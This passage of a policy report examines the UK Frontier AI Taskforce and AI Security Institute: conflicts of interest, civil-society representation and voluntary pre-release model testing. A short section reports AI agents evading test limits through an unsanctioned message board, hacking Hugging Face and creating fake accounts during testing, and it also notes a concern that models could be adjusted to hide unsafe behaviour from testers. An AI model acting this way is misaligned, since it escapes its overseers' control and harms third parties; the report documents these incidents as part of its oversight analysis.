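The letter's signatories also objected that the government had involved civil society in a "selective and limited" way. Kate Bell of the TUC said the government had denied unions proper representation. Mian thought the press had "massively oversold" the split between groups worried about present harms and those worried about extreme ones, and he pointed to the published list of civil society organisations that attended.

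Both accounts can be true. Kak took part on both days, and Marietje Schaake of Stanford chaired the roundtable on societal risks, which concluded that existing frontier AI posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". But the government's partners for its four official preparatory events were two learned societies (the Royal Society and the British Academy), a trade association (techUK) and a research institute (the Alan Turing Institute), none of which represents workers or people subjected to unfair algorithmic decisions.

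The government chose the guests, but the Taskforce's partnerships had a similar gap. Its 11 partners included no union, consumer group or human rights organisation. The Collective Intelligence Project was the partner most clearly focused on public participation and social questions.

### Ties to companies and effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and some of its largest funders give heavily to work on catastrophic AI risk. Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, based on the Citizens' investigation, argued that the movement and the AI companies had too much influence over the unit. The details were these:

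- Clifford's investment company had raised money from two co-founders of DeepMind.
- Bengio's research institute in Montreal had received $10 million from Google since 2016.
- David Krueger had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist funders.
- Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021. He had also advised Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder, when it gave OpenAI $30 million.

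DSIT should have answered when the Citizens asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, but it did not. Neither publication, however, identified a decision that any of these ties had changed. The ties also differ in kind. A shareholder gains when a company does well, while a researcher with a grant from Open Philanthropy may share its view of which risks matter. That is a reason to want other views on the team, not evidence of corruption. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes this criticism more carefully. AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, but thinks effective altruism and the closely related longtermism receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

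Hogarth had the clearest financial conflict, and the government dealt with it properly. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* records that he sold his stakes in the AI companies Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera at their June 2023 value, so that he gained nothing from events after his appointment. He also gave up any personal gain from Stability AI, and sold his stake in Faculty, a Taskforce partner, although the rules did not require it. He agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he held an interest. These steps addressed his financial interests, but they could not remove an investor's outlook or friendships.

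Clifford's later career has given the critics a stronger example. In 2026 he took a senior international role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, the public research agency. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who now chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Three days later Clifford announced that he would step down from ARIA, as Jones (2026) reported in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*. Onwurah's questions were about ARIA, but in January ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026) had also listed Clifford as vice-chair of the Institute's advisory board. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* notes that nobody has alleged any impropriety. A job in 2026 is poor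 evidence of bias in 2023, but it supports the Citizens' broader point that a small group of people moves between the companies and the bodies that oversee them.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

Later events support the Taskforce's decision to study loss of control early. The agent at Bletchley got stuck setting up an email account. In July 2026, as Onwurah's letter recounts, several OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and data. The same month, Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts during the Institute's testing. These incidents fall far short of human extinction, which remains speculative, but AI agents escaping their operators' control can no longer be called "far-fetched".

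The record on societal harm is much weaker. This work continued after Chowdhury's early departure, but the Institute said in February 2024 that its next studies would concentrate on psychological effects and how AI affects what people believe. In February 2025, the government renamed the Institute and announced that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", as Fortune (2025) reported. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that the change removed civil society's concerns from the Institute's scope.

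Hogarth responded that "the Institute's focus from the start has been on security". That is true of its priorities, but he left out the career advice test, which his team had built and shown to ministers at Bletchley. Labour ministers chose to drop bias fifteen months after the Taskforce ended. But the Taskforce had made that choice easy by including societal harm in its programme without the staff or partners to defend it.

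## Did companies give the access they had promised?

The Taskforce could decide which dangers to study, but it had no statutory power, so it needed the companies' permission to test unreleased models. The companies have let British officials test several important models before release, but they promised so little in writing that it is hard to say whether they broke any promises.

### The June 2023 promise

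Sunak secured the promise before the Taskforce had a chair. In May 2023 he met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street, and each agreed to let the government test new models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). The promise made public on 12 June was for "early or priority access". Officials had negotiated that wording with the companies but had not settled the technical details. The "or" also made the promise ambiguous, since a company could claim to have kept it by giving British researchers priority use of a model already on sale.

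A small team in Downing Street then had to work out what the companies had agreed to. The companies might hand over the model weights, install their models on government computers secure enough for classified questions, or just send a link to a model running on their own servers.

The government asked for the models' weights, and the companies refused. The weights were their most valuable property, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft. They also feared that if one government got them, others, including undemocratic ones, would ask too. The government dropped the request once it was clear that a chat interface would be enough for the tests it had in mind, and officials privately conceded that asking had been a mistake. TIME calls this an early lesson in who held the power. The episode also suggests that the government started negotiating before it knew what tests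 it wanted to run.

### What query access can show

The two sides settled on query access, with conditions. The companies would not log the government's tests on their servers or make individual testers identify themselves, and in return the testers would not type classified information into the models. Some researchers had worried that a company able to watch the tests might adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour.

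Under the second condition, testers have to use stand-ins. Geoffrey Irving, the Institute's chief scientist, told TIME that testers can, for example, ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. He argued that if the model can design advanced experiments for the harmless virus, it can do so for the dangerous one too. This works when the danger lies in general laboratory skill, but probably less well when it lies in a particular secret fact, because the tester can't ask about that fact.

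Testers who can only query a model can find a danger much more easily than they can rule one out, because the model may fail a test due to a poor question or a safeguard rather than a lack of ability. Irving accepted that the science of evaluation was not strong enough to "confidently rule out all risks", and said that some of the necessary experiments could only happen inside the companies.

The ban on logging also depends on trust, because a tester who connects to a company's servers has no obvious way to check what the company records.

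The critics are right that access was limited, but the lack of model weights was probably not the main constraint at first. In January 2025 the Institute still did not have the equipment and expertise to search a frontier model's weights for dangers. Irving said it would ask for the weights again, "more intensely", if that changed.

### The Bletchley statement on testing

On 30 October 2023, more than four months after Sunak's speech, the Taskforce said in its progress report that it was still working to secure access. Three days later, at Bletchley, Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" on testing.

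Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* lists the parties to the testing agreement. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The other parties were Britain, the United States, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the EU. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration the day before but did not join this agreement.

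According to the British government's summary, the parties recognised that governments and companies both had "a crucial role to play" in testing the next generation of models, before and after deployment. They would collaborate on tests for harms to national security, safety and society. Governments would build their own testing capacity and develop their own approaches to regulation. The summary did not commit any company to submit a particular model, or set out when testers would get a model, how long they would have it, or what kind of access they would get.

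Politicians described a firmer arrangement. Sunak spoke of "testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". By May 2024, Greg Clark, chair of the Commons science committee, was describing an "agreement that developers would submit new models to the AI Safety Institute", in a statement carried by Wired-Gov.

Sceptics have since argued that nobody should accuse the companies of breaking a commitment they cannot quote. That is partly fair, but the companies knew what ministers and MPs believed they had agreed to and did not publicly correct them. They also had an obvious reason not to contradict a prime minister in the middle of negotiations. Most likely, the two sides had an informal understanding and never agreed the details. If so, the companies could fall short of the spirit of that understanding without breaching any specific term, and the government had announced more than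 it had obtained.

### Missing models in 2024

In April 2024 Politico, citing four people close to the matter, reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without having let the Institute test them. Anthropic had released its latest models in March, also without British testing beforehand. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, complained about companies "jumping through hoops" in every jurisdiction and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Meta was not among the three companies that promised access in June 2023, but it had backed the Bletchley statement.

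One commentator wrote that people at the Institute and at one of the companies had said privately that the report was very wrong and that Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing unreleased models. This anonymous hearsay is weaker evidence than what Jack Clark and Clegg said on the record.

TIME later reported that the Institute had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its launch in February 2024, so at least one company was already giving access when Politico's story appeared. Later in 2024 the Institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, as both companies said in their launch documents. By the end of the year, all three companies that had promised access in June 2023 had given it for at least one major model before release. For OpenAI, the first publicly known case came more than a year after the promise.

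The Commons science committee reported on 28 May 2024, after Politico's story but before most of these tests. It praised the Institute's "impressive and growing" team but expressed "major concern" that the Institute could not access future models, according to Research Professional News. Computer Weekly's coverage shows that the committee was relying on Politico's reporting, so its concern does not independently confirm the story. Greg Clark wanted the next government to publicly name any developer that did not submit its models. Naming them would have needed no new law and would have forced the companies to say what they thought they had agreed to.

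### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The 2025 dispute was more about disclosure than access. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without a model card, the document that describes how a company built and tested a model. It published a six-page card three weeks later and a longer report in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". They cited further voluntary commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, where Google had promised to publicly report its risk assessments and disclose whether outside bodies had taken part in testing.

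The lawmakers also objected that Google would not confirm whether the Institute had tested the model. Google DeepMind then told Fortune that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, undergo checks "including by U.K. AISI" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). But it did not say whether the Institute had tested the model before the public could use it. In their letter, the lawmakers had asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, because Google had first released this one as a "preview".

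The lawmakers had a good case on late reporting, but Google's answer weakens any claim that it had shut the Institute out. Outsiders could not tell whether it had until a journalist asked, partly because the Institute itself often keeps its tests confidential.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House

By spring 2026 ministers spoke as if access were no longer in question. In May, according to Westminster Brief, one told MPs that the Institute had "engaged with all the frontier companies prior to the deployment of models", though "engaged with" could mean much less than "tested".

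In June the American government put export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users, and it later limited access to OpenAI's newest models. On 7 July the Commons science committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for such technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners in Project Glasswing, an industry group it had formed around the original Mythos. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that the company had not given the model to the Institute first, though it had given access to comparable American organisations. Ruberry (2026) wrote in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that some in Britain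 feared reviewing frontier AI would become "the sole province of Washington". The Cabinet Office replied that the Institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra just before its release.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the Institute until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official said that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, either American agencies tested GPT-6 Astra before the Institute did, or the policy had an exception.

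Anthropic appears to have complied. It had said at launch that Mythos 5.1 was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the American government to widen access. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

The White House asked to test models first, which is less drastic than a ban. But if a company releases its model as soon as the Americans finish testing, the British test comes too late to influence the release.

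On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that talks with the companies and the American government had enabled Britain "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He added that the Institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon.

The 17 days between the British official's confirmation and Narayan's statement do not show how long Britain lacked access. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 41 days before the statement, and Narayan did not say that the Institute now had it. The one model he named is made by Google, which was not one of the two companies in the reported request. His statement is good evidence that pre-release testing had continued in general, but weak evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI had resumed it on the old terms.

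### Was Mythos 5.1 the first?

Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the Institute before launch. The Financial Times called this the first time a company had kept a major model from the Institute before release. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes it only as the first time the Institute was excluded from pre-release tests of Anthropic's models.

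Both claims conflict with the record from 2024. If Politico was right, Anthropic released its March 2024 models without British testing, and OpenAI and Meta were about to do the same. Jack Clark's remarks about working out how government testing might operate suggest that Anthropic had no testing arrangement in place that spring. So Mythos 5.1 was probably the first publicly known case in which a company that had regularly given access stopped doing so. The cause was also different. In 2024 the companies found testing impractical or preferred to deal with the Americans, whereas in 2026 their own government asked them to wait.

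### Goodwill or law

Voluntary access had practical advantages in 2023. The government could start negotiating without waiting for an Act of Parliament, and it had little to threaten the companies with. Officials thought it very important to keep the companies friendly, because antagonising them could mean losing access to the models. The approach eventually led to tests of major models from all three companies.

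Voluntary access also leaves the Institute dependent on the companies it examines. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs", Irving told TIME, adding that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system. The Institute has not obviously become lenient with them, since in August 2026 it exposed unauthorised actions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. But it can't require companies to give it access to their next models. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, responded to the Mythos 5.1 report by saying that such an institute "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

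Labour came to power in 2024 promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI* reports that the government, in its response to the Commons science committee, agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said it would put the Institute on a statutory footing. In March 2025 Feryal Clark, a junior technology minister, was still promising a consultation "in due course". That July an MP asked whether the government planned to give the Institute statutory powers. Clark answered that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use, an approach that largely leaves out frontier models not yet in use.

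The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group on data and AI, proposed a fuller remedy on 13 July 2026, two months before the Mythos 5.1 dispute. It wanted a dedicated regulator that could compel companies to provide models for testing, set conditions for release and step in when it found harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The group praised the AI Security Institute's technical skill but thought it too disconnected from regulators. On this view, a right to test would not be enough, because the AI Security Institute could find a serious danger and still be unable to stop the release.

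MPs reached a similar conclusion in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026). They warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the company and the public body disagree about safety. The ten gaps they identified included the lack of statutory powers for model access and the lack of power to restrict or halt deployment.

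### The clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

On 19 October 2026, between those two reports, the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. A critic, Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described it as giving very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and make them test their own models, with sanctions for refusal. Smith also complained that it came at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving one day, 26 October, for real scrutiny.

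These descriptions are compatible, because a clause with a modest stated purpose can still grant wide powers and leave the details for later. Smith explains that if an energy company or data centre used a model, the model and its developer could both fall within the Bill's scope as a critical supplier. Because this route depends on a model already being in use, it would not obviously give the Institute a right to test one before release. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The clause had not provided one, and because it needs secondary legislation, it could not do so quickly even once in force.

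### Could a British law bind American companies?

Parliament can pass laws that apply to foreign companies, but enforcing them is harder. Britain could fine a company with offices or customers in the country, or stop it from selling there. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American group. The MPs acknowledged that most of the advanced models come from firms based in the United States and China, which are beyond Britain's "jurisdictional reach".

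A sales ban would also hurt Britain, which depends on foreign models for general use and increasingly for cyber defence. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulatory friction. Compulsory frontier testing cannot explain the British figure, because Britain had no such law, but the research shows that companies sometimes delay or withhold releases in particular markets.

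A statute would have helped most in 2024, when the companies wanted to sell in Britain and their own reluctance was the main obstacle. It would have done little about Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was offering that model only to American organisations, so Britain had no sales to block, and the White House had asked for the delay. If the US government turned such a request into an order, as it did with the export restrictions in June, a company might have to break one country's law to obey the other's, and would probably obey the American one.

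Access to the most sensitive models depends at least as much on the American government as on the companies. In TNW's report, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argued that Washington now treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and could see a British-led network of institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relies on the Institute beyond the next two years "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, told the same report's readers that withholding Mythos 5.1 set a "worrying precedent", and noted that the British institute has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. That capacity is Britain's best argument in Washington, because if the Institute finds flaws that American testers miss, the United States also loses by withholding models from it.
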